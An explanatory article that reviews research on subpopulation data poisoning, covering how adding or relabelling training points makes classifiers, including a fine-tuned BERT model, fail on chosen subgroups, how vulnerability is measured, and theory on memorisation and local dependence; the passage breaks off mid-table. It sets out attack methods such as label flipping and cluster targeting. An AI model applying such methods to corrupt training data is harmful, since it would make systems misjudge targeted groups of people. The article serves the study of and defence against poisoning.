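# Which subpopulations of a classifier's inputs are most vulnerable to data poisoning, and why

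## What is subpopulation poisoning, and how is vulnerability to it measured?

In subpopulation poisoning, an attacker corrupts part of a machine-learning classifier's training data so that the classifier fails on one subgroup of inputs (a subpopulation) but stays accurate on the rest. The subgroup could be photographs of older men, job applicants with a certain education, or one family of malware. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced the attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* and found that the same procedure did great harm to some subgroups and very little to others. Researchers still only partly understand why, and the question is harder to answer because they have measured vulnerability in two ways that can rank the same subgroups differently.

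### How training data shape a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A standard test case in this field is UCI Adult, a set of US census records. The classifier uses details such as a person's age, occupation and education to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each record is a list of numbers (the features) with the right answer (the label).

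Nobody writes the sorting rule by hand. Developers choose a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a training algorithm sets those numbers by means of a loss, a score of how wrong the formula is on a given example. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, work with one of the simplest classifiers, the linear support vector machine. It multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results with a constant $b$, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. On an example with features $x$ and label $y$, its hinge loss is

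$$\max\{0,\ 1 - y(w^\top x + b)\}$$

and a small penalty on large weights comes on top. If the total for some record is 2 and its label is +1, the loss is 0. Change the label to −1 and the loss on the very same record is 3. Training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over the whole training set. Neural networks have many more parameters and usually a different loss, but the principle carries over: the algorithm takes a random batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss on that batch fastest, makes the change, and repeats.

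Each input can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another. It is a straight line for a linear model with two features, but a neural network can bend it. Training minimises the average loss over all points, so every point contributes to where the boundary ends up. A group of wrongly labelled points adds loss, which the training algorithm can reduce by moving the boundary to the other side of them, although this increases the loss on any correctly labelled points the boundary crosses. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article by Rose, Suya and Evans, animates this process. As poison points enter the training set one after another, the line tilts until most of the chosen subgroup lies on the wrong side.

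The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning broadly, as an adversarial attack during the training stage. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish it from evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a model that is already trained. Attackers can poison training data because developers collect it from many sources they cannot check. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker could have injected data with a small number of Reddit accounts. NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training, but lists real cases, including spammers who sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

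Here, the clean model is the one trained on the original data, and the poisoned model is the one trained on the data with the attacker's changes.

### Between one input and all of them

Most earlier work on poisoning studied one of two kinds of attack. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. This makes the model useless, but anyone who monitors its performance will notice the drop. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to get one chosen input, or a small fixed set, misclassified. Overall accuracy barely changes, but the attacker has to know the inputs in advance and gains nothing from any others.

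A subpopulation attack lies between these two. The attacker picks a kind of input and succeeds if the classifier makes errors on members of that kind that nobody had seen when the attack took place. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which other researchers poisoned an image classifier to misread green cars. Those researchers tested only the specific green-car pictures they attacked, so the experiment does not show whether the error extended to green cars in general, which a subpopulation attack would have to show.

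Subpopulation poisoning differs from a backdoor attack, which also affects inputs the attacker has never seen, in that it needs no trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 backdoor attack that Severi and Oprea (2021) discuss alongside subpopulation poisoning in *Poisoning attacks*, the attacker stamps a small pattern on some training images and gives them a false label. The resulting model classifies ordinary street signs correctly but misclassifies any sign that bears the pattern, so someone has to put the pattern on the sign. A subpopulation attack causes the model to misclassify natural, unaltered inputs from the subgroup. It therefore suits an attacker who can't alter inputs when the model is used, such as one who wants an employment screening model to reject applicants from a certain demographic group.

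The attacker in the original paper is fairly weak. The attacker can add points to the training set but cannot remove or edit any, and sees neither the model's parameters nor the training data. The attacker does have a separate auxiliary dataset from the same source, enough computing power to train a comparable model, and, in most of the experiments, knowledge of the victim's type of model.

### The formal definition

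Jagielski and colleagues pick out the subgroup with a filter function $F$, which returns 1 for inputs in the subgroup and 0 for all others. Write $D$ for the clean training set, $D_p$ for the attacker's points, and $A$ for the training algorithm, so that $f = A(D)$ is the clean model and $f_p = A(D \cup D_p)$ the poisoned one. For a random input $x$ with true label $y$, target damage is then

$$\text{Target} = \Pr\big(f_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1\big) - \Pr\big(f(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1\big)$$

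Target damage is the poisoned model's error rate on the subgroup minus the clean model's error rate on the same subgroup. If accuracy on the subgroup falls from 90% to 60%, target damage is 0.30. Collateral damage is the same difference measured on everyone outside the subgroup, where $F(x) = 0$. The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage with few poison points. The researcher estimates both kinds of damage on test data not used in training.

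This definition doesn't specify how to weigh target damage against collateral damage, so an attack does not get a single score. Collateral damage is also averaged over all inputs outside the subgroup, so it can look negligible even when the subgroup's neighbours are badly affected. For example, an attack that causes the classifier to misclassify 100 neighbouring inputs out of 10,000 has collateral damage of only 0.01.

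The filter function $F$ also determines where a subpopulation attack falls between a targeted attack, where $F$ picks out a single point, and an availability attack, where $F$ picks out every possible input.

### FeatureMatch and ClusterMatch

The definition works with any filter, so in principle a hundred unrelated inputs could count as a subgroup. Jagielski and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the members lie close together under some measure of distance. They propose two ways to form such subgroups.

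In FeatureMatch, the attacker chooses values for some annotated attributes, and the subgroup consists of every input that matches all of them exactly. On UCI Adult, for example, the attributes education, race and gender can define a subgroup of Black women whose education ended with high school. The attributes need not be among the model's inputs. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the classifier predicts gender from pixels alone, but the subgroups are defined by race and age annotations.

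ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a neural network on the auxiliary data, runs each input through it, and records the numbers an internal layer produces as the input's representation. Inputs the network processes similarly tend to have similar representations. The attacker compresses these to a few dimensions (ten, in the experiments that tuned the method) and applies k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters around central points. Each cluster is a candidate subgroup, and a new input belongs to the cluster whose centre is nearest. The clusters typically show trends a person can recognise but don't form clean categories. For example, one cluster from UTKFace contained older white men, with a few exceptions.

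FeatureMatch produces groups that are meaningful to people, while ClusterMatch produces groups of inputs that the model represents similarly. The ClusterMatch groups were generally easier to poison.

Later studies adapted both methods. Rose and colleagues cluster artificial two-dimensional data directly, without a neural network, and on UCI Adult they form subgroups from up to three attributes at a time, such as people who have never worked and have some college education. In both cases they keep only points with the negative label, which on UCI Adult means people who earn $50,000 or less. Every member of a subgroup then has the same correct label, so success for the attacker has one clear meaning. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) divides the data into $2^m$ non-overlapping subgroups, one for each combination of $m$ chosen yes-or-no annotations.

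### Label flipping

The simplest way to poison a subgroup is label flipping, where the attacker adds realistic inputs from the subgroup to the training set with the wrong label. Severi and Oprea illustrate this with a linear model and clusters of coloured points. At first the model puts the orange cluster in the same class as the blue one. The attacker then adds points from the orange region with the green cluster's label, and after training the model puts most of the orange cluster in the green class.

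Label flipping can mean either adding mislabelled points or relabelling existing ones, and papers do not always emphasize which they mean. In the attack used by Jagielski and colleagues, if the subgroup has $m$ clean training points, the attacker draws $\alpha m$ more inputs from the same subgroup in the auxiliary data, gives them all one wrong label, and adds them to the training set, leaving the clean points unchanged. In the attack used by Gupta and colleagues, the attacker selects some of the subgroup's existing training points and inverts their labels. Zhao and colleagues also describe label attacks as changing the labels of selected samples but not their features. Relabelling requires access to the existing labels, so adding points suits an outsider who can only contribute data.

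The number $\alpha$ is the poisoning ratio: poisoned points in the subgroup divided by clean ones. To reach a given ratio by relabelling, the attacker has to flip $\alpha m/(1+\alpha)$ of the $m$ points, because each flip adds a poisoned point and also removes a clean one. With either version the poisoned share of the subgroup comes to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

so $\alpha = 1$ leaves the subgroup's labels evenly split between right and wrong, and $\alpha = 2$ makes two thirds of them wrong. For a subgroup of 120 training points the numbers look like this:

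| α | Wrong labels if the attacker adds | Wrong labels if the attacker relabels | Correct labels left (adding / relabelling) | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 120 / 80 | one third |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 120 / 60 | one half |
| 2 | 240 | 80 | 120 / 40 | two thirds |
| 4 | 480 | 96 | 120 / 24 | four fifths |

These poisoning ratios are high. At a ratio of 1, the training data for the subgroup contain as many false labels as true ones. The attack is still inconspicuous because the subgroup is a small part of the whole training set. For example, 120 extra points are only 1% of a training set of 12,000.

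The shares are equal in the two versions, but the attacks are not quite equivalent. At $\alpha = 2$, the adding attacker triples the subgroup from 120 points to 360, and so triples its weight in the total loss relative to the rest of the data, whereas the relabelling attacker leaves it at 120. It would therefore be unwise to treat the same $\alpha$ as the same attack when comparing damage figures from the two papers.

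The clean points of a subgroup do not always share one label. Gupta and colleagues invert the label of each point they select, so every poisoned point is mislabeled. Jagielski and colleagues give all the added points a single label that differs from the subgroup's majority class, and this label may be correct for a minority of inputs. The fractions in the table are therefore exact for a subgroup with one true label and approximate for a mixed one.

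Label flipping doesn't change the inputs. Stronger attacks also choose the features of the poison points so that each point moves the decision boundary as far as possible. The second measure of vulnerability depends a good deal on the strength of the attack.

### Measure one: fix the dose, record the damage

Jagielski and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both fix the poisoning ratio, train a poisoned model, and record the target damage. In the notation of accuracy rather than error, the quantity is

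$$\text{target damage}(\alpha) = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{poisoned}, \alpha}$$

where both accuracies refer to unseen inputs from the subgroup. The usual settings are 0.5, 1 and 2 in the original paper, and 1 and 2 in the later one, which goes up to 4 on one dataset. High target damage means a vulnerable subgroup.

The original paper mostly reports the mean damage over the one, five or ten worst-affected subgroups, which shows how much harm an attacker can do when free to choose the victim. *Fragile Giants* instead reports averages over all the subgroups it attacked, along with many individual values. An average over the five worst subgroups will be higher than an average over all of them, even if the classifiers are equally fragile.

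### Measure two: fix the damage, count the dose

The other approach is to set the amount of error that counts as success and look for the smallest set of poison points that produces it. Suya and colleagues had already done this in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), where the goal was 0% accuracy on the subgroup. They counted the points their own attack needed, then ran a label-flipping attack with the same number and compared the results.

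Rose and colleagues turned the count into a definition. An attack on subgroup $P$ with desired label $y_t$ succeeds if the poisoned model $h_p$ gives that label to at least a fraction $r$ of the subgroup:

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}[h_p(x) = y_t] \ \ge\ r$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the left side is the share of the subgroup that receives the attacker's label. The attack difficulty is then

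$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{|S_p|}{|S_c|}$$

where $S_p$ is the smallest poison set that succeeds and $S_c$ is the entire clean training set. A difficulty of 0.05 means that the attacker has to add one poison point for every twenty clean ones. Here a high number means a robust subgroup, the reverse of target damage.

They set $r$ at 50% and checked it on test data. In earlier experiments they had required 100%, and the result often depended on a few outliers. A subgroup could look very hard to poison because two or three members far from the others needed hundreds of extra points. They lowered the requirement to half the members because they wanted to explain difficulty by properties of the subgroup as a whole. The choice is sensible but somewhat arbitrary, since an attack that produces 49% error counts as a failure and one that produces 50% counts as a success.

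No one knows the smallest poison set that would work, only the smallest that some attack has found. The main attack in this study, the model-targeted attack of Suya and colleagues, starts from a target model, a classifier that already makes the errors the attacker wants, and adds points until the poisoned model comes close enough to it. A poor target model requires more points, because the attack also reproduces the target's features that are unrelated to the subgroup. In one artificial example, the same subgroup took 87 points with a good target model and 647 with a bad one. Rose and colleagues therefore built target models with errors on the subgroup from 50% to 100%, in steps of five percentage points, ran several rounds of attacks, and kept the successful attack that used the fewest points. Their result is an upper bound on the true difficulty. The method also yields a lower bound, but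 only on the number of points needed to reproduce a given target model exactly, and an attacker who wants only 50% error may not have to do that.

### How the two measures relate

Two measures of vulnerability can be read from a curve that plots the error on one subgroup against the number of poison points in one attack. Target damage is the increase in error, relative to no poisoning, at a chosen number of poison points. Attack difficulty is the number of poison points at which the error crosses 50%, divided by the size of the training set. Rose and colleagues mention an alternative that they left for future work, the maximum achievable error as a function of the number of poison points, which comes close to the full curve.

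The measures also count the dose against different totals. If an attacker adds $\alpha m$ points to a training set of $n$, the fraction that enters the difficulty measure is

$$\frac{|S_p|}{|S_c|} = \alpha \cdot \frac{m}{n}$$

so the same $\alpha$ is a larger outlay for a larger subgroup, a fact that complicates every claim about the effect of size.

The two measures also differ in how they treat the clean model's mistakes. Suppose the clean model misclassifies 45% of a subgroup. The attack succeeds once the error rises by another five percentage points, so the difficulty will probably be low, but the target damage at that point is only 0.05. Now suppose the clean model misclassifies 60% of a subgroup. The attacker's goal is already met with an empty poison set, so the difficulty is zero. Rose and colleagues call such subgroups trivially vulnerable. Measured by target damage, the same subgroup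 looks much less vulnerable, because the damage cannot exceed 0.40 when the clean model classifies only 40% of the inputs correctly.

A difficulty of zero reflects only the clean model's behaviour, so they analysed only subgroups that need at least one poison point. This removed 9,591 of 21,908 subgroups in the artificial data and 1,602 of 4,338 on UCI Adult. The subgroups removed from UCI Adult consist of people with incomes of $50,000 or less, at least half of whom the clean model already classifies as earning more.

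## How much do subpopulations differ in vulnerability?

Jagielski and colleagues attacked subgroups in four datasets with the same label-flipping procedure and measured the damage to each targeted subgroup at fixed poisoning ratios. At a ratio of 2, the worst-hit subgroup in each experiment lost between 20 and 67 percentage points of accuracy, while some others lost only one or two. There are good reasons to think that subgroups differ in vulnerability, but these figures exaggerate the differences because many of the subgroups are tiny and the paper picks out the worst ones after the attack.

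### The experiments

The four datasets are UCI Adult, UTKFace, CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photographs in ten classes) and IMDB (50,000 film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative). Jagielski and colleagues split each dataset into three parts that don't overlap: a training set for the victim, an auxiliary set for the attacker and a test set for measuring the damage. On UTKFace, for example, these contain 7,000, 7,000 and 6,054 faces.

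Severi and Oprea call the attack gray-box because the attacker has only partial knowledge of the victim's system, but knowing the type of model mattered a good deal. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker formed clusters with a different network from the victim's. At a ratio of 1, the worst-hit cluster lost 16.1 points, less than a quarter of what the worst-hit cluster lost when the attacker used the right network. The ten worst-hit clusters lost 15.5 points on average, so the differences among them almost disappeared too. A cluster's vulnerability therefore seems to depend partly on whether the victim model treats the cluster's members as similar.

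The results in this section are mostly for what the paper calls small models. For Adult, the small model is a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units, and for CIFAR-10 it is a small image network trained from scratch. For UTKFace and IMDB, Jagielski and colleagues took large pretrained networks (VGG-16 for images, BERT for text) and retrained only the last part, which has about 8,000 parameters for UTKFace.

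On Adult, FeatureMatch combined education, race and gender, and dropped any subgroup with fewer than 10 or more than 100 members. On UTKFace, it combined five race labels with four age bands, giving at most 20 subgroups. ClusterMatch divided each dataset into 100 clusters. The IMDB attacks covered only a sample of these, drawn from clusters on which the model had low, medium and high confidence, because attacking all 100 would have taken too long.

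The table gives target damage in percentage points. Each cell has three values, for poisoning ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Dataset and method | Worst subgroup | Mean of worst 5 | Mean of worst 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, FeatureMatch | 40.0 / 40.0 / 40.0 | 9.4 / 14.0 / 19.2 | 5.4 / 8.6 / 14.4 |
| Adult, FeatureMatch | 31.1 / 46.7 / 25.0 | 14.3 / 21.0 / 19.5 | 10.3 / 14.8 / 16.0 |
| UTKFace, ClusterMatch | 22.2 / 22.2 / 55.6 | 9.4 / 13.2 / 33.5 | 7.3 / 12.8 / 29.4 |
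| Adult, ClusterMatch | 33.3 / 37.5 / 66.7 | 19.1 / 34.3 / 36.7 | 12.1 / 24.0 / 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ClusterMatch | 23.6 / 34.8 / 53.5 | 16.3 / 32.7 / 48.0 | 13.6 / 29.7 / 41.8 |
| IMDB, ClusterMatch | 3.8 / 4.9 / 20.3 | 1.4 / 2.9 / 6.1 | 1.0 / 1.8 / 3.6 |

Some of these averages come mostly from one subpopulation. With FeatureMatch on UTKFace at a ratio of 0.5, five subgroups lost a mean of 9.4 points, but one lost 40 and the other four averaged less than 2. On IMDB at a ratio of 2, the worst cluster lost 20.3 points and the next four lost about 2.5 each. Losses were more even among the worst clusters on CIFAR-10, where the top ten lost 41.8 points on average and the maximum was 53.5.

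The table covers only the top of each ranking. Ten subgroups make up at least half of the UTKFace subgroups under FeatureMatch but only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 clusters, and the other ninety clusters could each have lost 30 points or none. Jagielski and colleagues note that not all subgroups are easy to attack, and that none fell to 0% accuracy even at a ratio of 2.

Accuracy outside the subgroups barely changed. At a ratio of 1, attacks on the five worst clusters lowered it by a mean of 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and Adult and 0.3 points on UTKFace, while on IMDB it rose slightly.

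### Who the worst-hit subgroups were

FeatureMatch subgroups have plain descriptions, so we can tell which people the poisoned model misclassifies. Oprea and Severi's lecture slides, *Special Topics in Security and Privacy* (2021), list three examples from the paper. The easiest UTKFace subgroup to attack is Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, for whom poisoning lowered gender classification accuracy from 100% to 60%. Accuracy on white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. On Adult, accuracy on Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at a ratio of 2.

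Minorities are not always more vulnerable. In a short 2019 workshop version of the study, Jagielski and colleagues ranked 35 FeatureMatch subgroups on Adult by target damage. Five of the top six subgroups consisted of white men with little education, and the other consisted of highly educated white women. The poisoned model predicted higher incomes for the men and lower incomes for the women. Target damage counts errors in either direction, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the attack disadvantaged the subgroup.

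### How much of this could be noise?

Some of these percentages are based on very few people. In the 2019 version, one Adult cluster had 16 training records, and ten poison records cut the accuracy on it from 82.35% to 39.22%. An accuracy of 82.35% is 14 correct out of 17, so the cluster probably had 17 test records, each accounting for almost six percentage points. Jagielski and colleagues excluded subgroups with fewer than ten samples as too small to support conclusions, but subgroups of ten or fifteen are only slightly more reliable.

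The 40-point loss on UTKFace also seems to come from a very small group, since two errors among five faces would produce it, as would four among ten. The loss was identical at all three ratios, although the highest used four times as much poison as the lowest. Perhaps the attack had already caused every error it could at the lowest ratio, but with so few faces, the identical losses could just as well be a coincidence.

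Picking the worst subgroup makes the problem worse. Suppose that 35 subgroups are all equally vulnerable. The clean model classifies everyone correctly, and after the attack every member of every subgroup has a 10% chance of being misclassified. The true target damage is then 10 points everywhere, with no spread at all. Now measure it with ten test records per subgroup, so that a single error counts for 10 points. The chance that a given subgroup shows at least three errors, and so an apparent damage of 30 points or more, is

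$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.07$$

This is unlikely for any one subgroup, but the chance that at least one of the 35 shows it is

$$1 - 0.93^{35} \approx 0.92$$

On average, the worst subgroup in this example appears to lose about 33 points, more than three times the true loss. With 100 test records per subgroup, the average maximum drops to about 17 points. Even with ten records, an apparent loss of 50 points or more occurs in only about 6% of such experiments. Such noise could therefore account for much, but probably not all, of the 46.7-point loss on Adult.

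Training also adds noise. On Adult with FeatureMatch, the greatest damage to any subgroup falls from 46.7 points at a ratio of 1 to 25.0 at a ratio of 2, so the subgroup that lost 46.7 points lost at most 25 when the attacker doubled the poison. Chance in the choice of test records can't explain this if the records are the same at both ratios. Jagielski and colleagues attribute it to the neural network's loss function, which is not convex. Such a function has many low points, and training can end up in a different one after a small change in the data. When they used models with a convex loss, more poison always did more damage.

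The 2019 results contain an even larger swing. Averaged over three trials, the worst Adult cluster lost 92.3 points when the attacker added five poison records for every three clean ones, but no cluster lost more than 66.7 when the attacker added two for every clean one. An average of 66.7 could even mean that the cluster lost 100 points in two trials and none in the third, but three trials are too few to tell.

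On Adult with FeatureMatch, only the maximum loss varies erratically with the poisoning ratio. Losses in the subgroups ranked just below the worst rise with the ratio, as expected. The second- to fifth-worst subgroups lost an average of 10.1, 14.6 and 18.1 points at the three ratios, and the next five lost 6.3, 8.6 and 12.5. The maximum also varies between the paper's own experiments. Its test of defences again lists the most damaged UTKFace clusters for training without any defence, and at a ratio of 2 the worst one lost 48 points instead of 55.6.

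The worst cluster is also not always the same one across the three ratios. On Adult, Jagielski and colleagues report that the worst cluster's size averages 48.3 over those ratios, but the average would be a whole number if the same cluster had been worst every time.

An attacker who rehearses the attack on auxiliary data and picks the subgroup with the highest damage will, on average, see less damage in the real attack, because the highest measurement was partly luck. A researcher can avoid this overestimate by choosing the worst subgroup on one half of the test data and measuring the damage on the other half. The means over five and ten subgroups are also biased this way, but less so.

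### Evidence from larger samples

Some of the differences are too large, or are based on too many predictions, to be due to chance in a small test set. The Adult cluster that lost 92.3 points in 2019 had 47 training records and probably around 50 test records, since the test set was about as large as the training set. The clean model classified all of the cluster's test records correctly, while the poisoned models classified fewer than 8% of them correctly.

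On IMDB the worst clusters averaged 207 training reviews. If Jagielski and colleagues tested on all the reviews left over from training, a cluster of that size has around 400 test reviews and a sampling error of about two percentage points on its accuracy. The worst cluster lost 20.3 points, far more than the 2.5 or so lost by the next four clusters. Random variation in training could still have contributed to that loss, since no IMDB cluster lost more than 4.9 points at a ratio of 1.

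Another experiment in the same paper reduces both kinds of noise. It uses Witches' Brew, a targeted attack by Geiping and colleagues that slightly changes the pixels of training images and leaves their labels correct. Jagielski and colleagues chose 30 CIFAR-10 images from a single cluster as targets, poisoned 500 training images, trained eight models and recorded the share of targets that the models misclassified. They did this 24 times. The attack succeeded on 95.1% of the targets in the best case and on 13.4% on average. The ten most successful attacks averaged 26.4%, so the other fourteen averaged about 4%.

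Each of these rates comes from 240 predictions, so a few stray errors can't produce a gap between 95% and 4%. However, the rates measure errors on images the attacker had picked in advance, not on unseen members of the cluster, so they don't measure target damage. Each set of targets also got only one set of poison images, and a lucky set could have helped the best case.

Rose and colleagues provide the best evidence that subgroups really do differ in vulnerability, although they measured how hard each subgroup was to attack, not how much damage the attack did to it. They analysed about 15,000 subgroups instead of reporting only the worst few. Their attack is also stronger than random label flipping, so a subgroup is less likely to look robust merely because the attacker chose poor poison points. They used a linear support vector machine, which has a convex loss, so training it twice on the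 same data gives essentially the same model.

Difficulty still varied widely. In one artificial dataset with well-separated classes, the illustrated attacks needed from just over 5% to just under 36% of the training set. The artificial datasets shown in the paper have 2,000 points in 16 clusters, or about 125 per cluster, so a few unusual points matter much less than in a subgroup of ten. The Adult results deserve a little more caution because Rose and colleagues set no minimum subgroup size there, requiring only that a subgroup occur in both the training and the test data. Some of the extreme values may come from subgroups with only one or two test records.

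Gupta and colleagues likewise avoid the problem of the lucky maximum by averaging over all the subgroups they attacked, but an average doesn't show how much the subgroups differ. More tellingly, Rose and colleagues also found that attack difficulty correlates strongly with the model loss difference in both the artificial data and Adult. The model loss difference compares how well the clean model and a target model fit the clean training data. Researchers can calculate it before adding any poison points, and it would not predict attack difficulty if the differences between subgroups were mostly noise.

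## Why can a model be made wrong about one subgroup and stay right about the rest?

A model's prediction on an input depends more on some training examples than on others. A model is fully locally dependent if its prediction on an input depends only on the labels in that input's subgroup. Wrong labels in one subgroup then change the model's predictions only in that subgroup. Jagielski et al. and Gupta et al. both prove that an attacker can defeat such a model. Their proofs also imply that every subgroup with clean labels would fail at the same poisoning ratio, which does not happen in experiments. Much of the variation between subgroups must therefore come from the ways real models fall short of full local dependence.

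### Why accurate models memorise rare cases

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman set out to explain why neural networks fit almost every label in their training data, even the labels of outliers and plain mistakes. He counts a label as memorised if the model gets the example right only because that example was in the training set. For example $i$, with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the degree of memorisation is

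$$\Pr[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h_{-i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $h$ is a model trained on all the data and $h_{-i}$ a model trained without example $i$.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. Some subpopulations will appear exactly once in a training set.

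Such a lone example may come from a subpopulation that makes up about $1/n$ of all data, or from one so rare that its label will hardly ever matter. In the first case, new members of the subpopulation will turn up when the model is in use, and learning the label improves accuracy on them. In the second, fitting the label does almost no harm. The training algorithm can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so the best policy is to fit all such examples.

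Feldman's theorem puts a price on doing otherwise. Each lone example that the model fails to fit adds, on average, $\tau_1$ to its error on new data, where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. He works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With two classes, an algorithm that guesses on these examples gets half of them wrong, which costs

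$$0.17n \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.47}{n} \approx 0.04$$

or four percentage points of error, on top of the 8.5% that even the best algorithm would make.

The same argument applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled example is the only one from its subpopulation, nothing else in the data contradicts it, and the model should fit it as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other. If the subpopulation has many other examples, the algorithm can infer the correct label from them, and fitting the mistake may do harm. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, concludes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subgroups. An algorithm that ignored every out-of-place label would therefore lose accuracy on rare subgroups.

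Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later looked for this effect in real image collections. They found that removing certain training images with memorised labels lowered accuracy on a similar test image but not noticeably on the others. This is direct evidence that neural networks can depend on individual examples in a very local way, at least for unusual images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites studies of text that also support the theory, but describes it as unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

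A memorised label improves accuracy on new data only if it also affects the model's predictions on other members of the same subpopulation. Feldman calls this coupling. Coupling clearly holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the label of the closest training example, if each subpopulation forms a tight cluster away from the others. Feldman also proves it for certain linear classifiers when the inputs have far more features than there are training examples and the subpopulations are nearly uncorrelated. He doesn't prove it for deep neural networks but considers it likely, because their last hidden layer behaves somewhat like both of these kinds of classifier.

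### The majority argument

Jagielski and colleagues simplify this model to study poisoning. Their data come from $k$ subgroups that don't overlap, each with its own proportion of positive labels. The learner is given each input's subgroup and must assign a single label to each subgroup. It is locally dependent if the label it assigns to a subgroup depends only on that subgroup's training labels.

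Suppose that such a learner minimises the number of training errors. Take a subgroup with $a$ correctly labelled points and $b$ wrongly labelled ones:

1. If the learner assigns the correct label to the subgroup, it makes $b$ errors there.
2. If it assigns the wrong label, it makes $a$ errors there.
3. The choice has no effect on errors in other subgroups, so the learner picks whichever label gives fewer errors in this one.
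4. It therefore picks the wrong label as soon as $b$ exceeds $a$.

Every member of the subgroup then gets the wrong label, including inputs nobody had seen at the time of the attack. The labels in all other subgroups don't change, so the learner's answers there stay the same and collateral damage is zero.

For a subgroup whose clean labels are all correct, $b/a$ is the poisoning ratio. The attack has no effect when the ratio is below 1, and lowers accuracy on the subgroup from 100% to 0% when it is above 1. With 120 clean points, an attacker who adds points needs 121, while one who can relabel existing points needs to change only 61.

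The theorem of Jagielski and colleagues applies this to the smallest subgroup. If $n$ training points fall into $k$ subgroups, the smallest has at most $n/k$ of them. According to the theorem, an attacker needs at most $n/k$ added points to make every locally dependent learner that minimises training errors less than 50% likely to return the classifier it would have returned without them. With 10,000 points and 50 subgroups, that is at most 200 points, or 2% of the training set.

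The attack in their proof adds a copy of every point in the smallest subgroup with its label flipped, so the correct and incorrect labels tie. A learner that breaks ties at random would keep its original answer half the time, and one that breaks ties in favour of the correct label would always keep it. Adding one more mislabelled point breaks the tie in favour of the wrong label, so the slip does not affect the substance of the result.

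The bound of $n/k$ also overestimates how many poison points are needed when subgroups differ a lot in size. In an example from the same paper, 1,000 training points fall into five subgroups, and the smallest makes up 1% of the distribution. The general bound is 200 poison points, but 20 are enough with a probability above 99%, because the smallest subgroup is expected to have ten members and very rarely has twenty.

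Gupta and colleagues extend the result to every subgroup and to attackers who relabel existing points. They also introduce degrees of local dependence. A learner is $\delta$-local if, for any training point, the distribution of its predictions on that point differs by at most $\delta$ from the distribution of its predictions on a random member of the same subgroup. If training always gives the same model and $\delta = 0.1$, at most a tenth of any training point's subgroup gets a different prediction from that point.

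This definition measures whether the members of a subgroup are treated alike, but not which labels determine the answer. An algorithm that gave every input the most common label in the whole training set would have $\delta = 0$, even though its answer depends on the labels of every subgroup. The proof therefore also requires the learner to choose the majority label of each subgroup separately.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a subgroup that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the distribution. For a learner with $\delta = 0$ that minimises training errors, it states that an attack of $2\gamma n$ flipped labels causes misclassification with probability

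$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{9\gamma n}{5}\right)$$

The budget is oddly large, because the subgroup has only about $\gamma n$ training points. If the subgroup has an expected 100 points, the budget is 200 flips, twice the expected number of labels. The proof uses this number so that the flips exceed half the subgroup even if it is up to four times its expected size. In practice an attacker can count the points and flip just over half. For an expected 100 points, 60 flips would be enough about 97% of the time. The theorem is therefore useful for its majority argument, but its budget is a poor estimate of how many flips an attack needs.

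Neither theorem explains why subgroups differ. In a fully locally dependent model, all subgroups with clean labels would have the same target damage, which would be zero at a ratio of 0.5 and 100 percentage points at a ratio of 2. Attack difficulty would vary only because larger subgroups take more poisoned points to outvote.

### Why real models don't fail all at once

The majority argument is wrong at both high and low ratios of false to correct labels. In the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, no subgroup fell to 0% accuracy even at a ratio of 2, where two thirds of its labels were wrong. The five worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters already lost accuracy at a ratio of 0.5, where correct labels outnumbered false ones by two to one, and lost about three times as much at a ratio of 2.

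One possible reason is that a model can depend entirely on a subgroup's labels without treating the subgroup as a unit. Consider a classifier that gives each input the majority label among its nearest training points, and a large subgroup that lies far from all others. The clean labels are all correct, and the attacker adds random members with the wrong label. The expected error on new members then depends on how many neighbours the classifier consults:

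| Neighbours consulted | Error at α = 0.5 | Error at α = 1 | Error at α = 2 |
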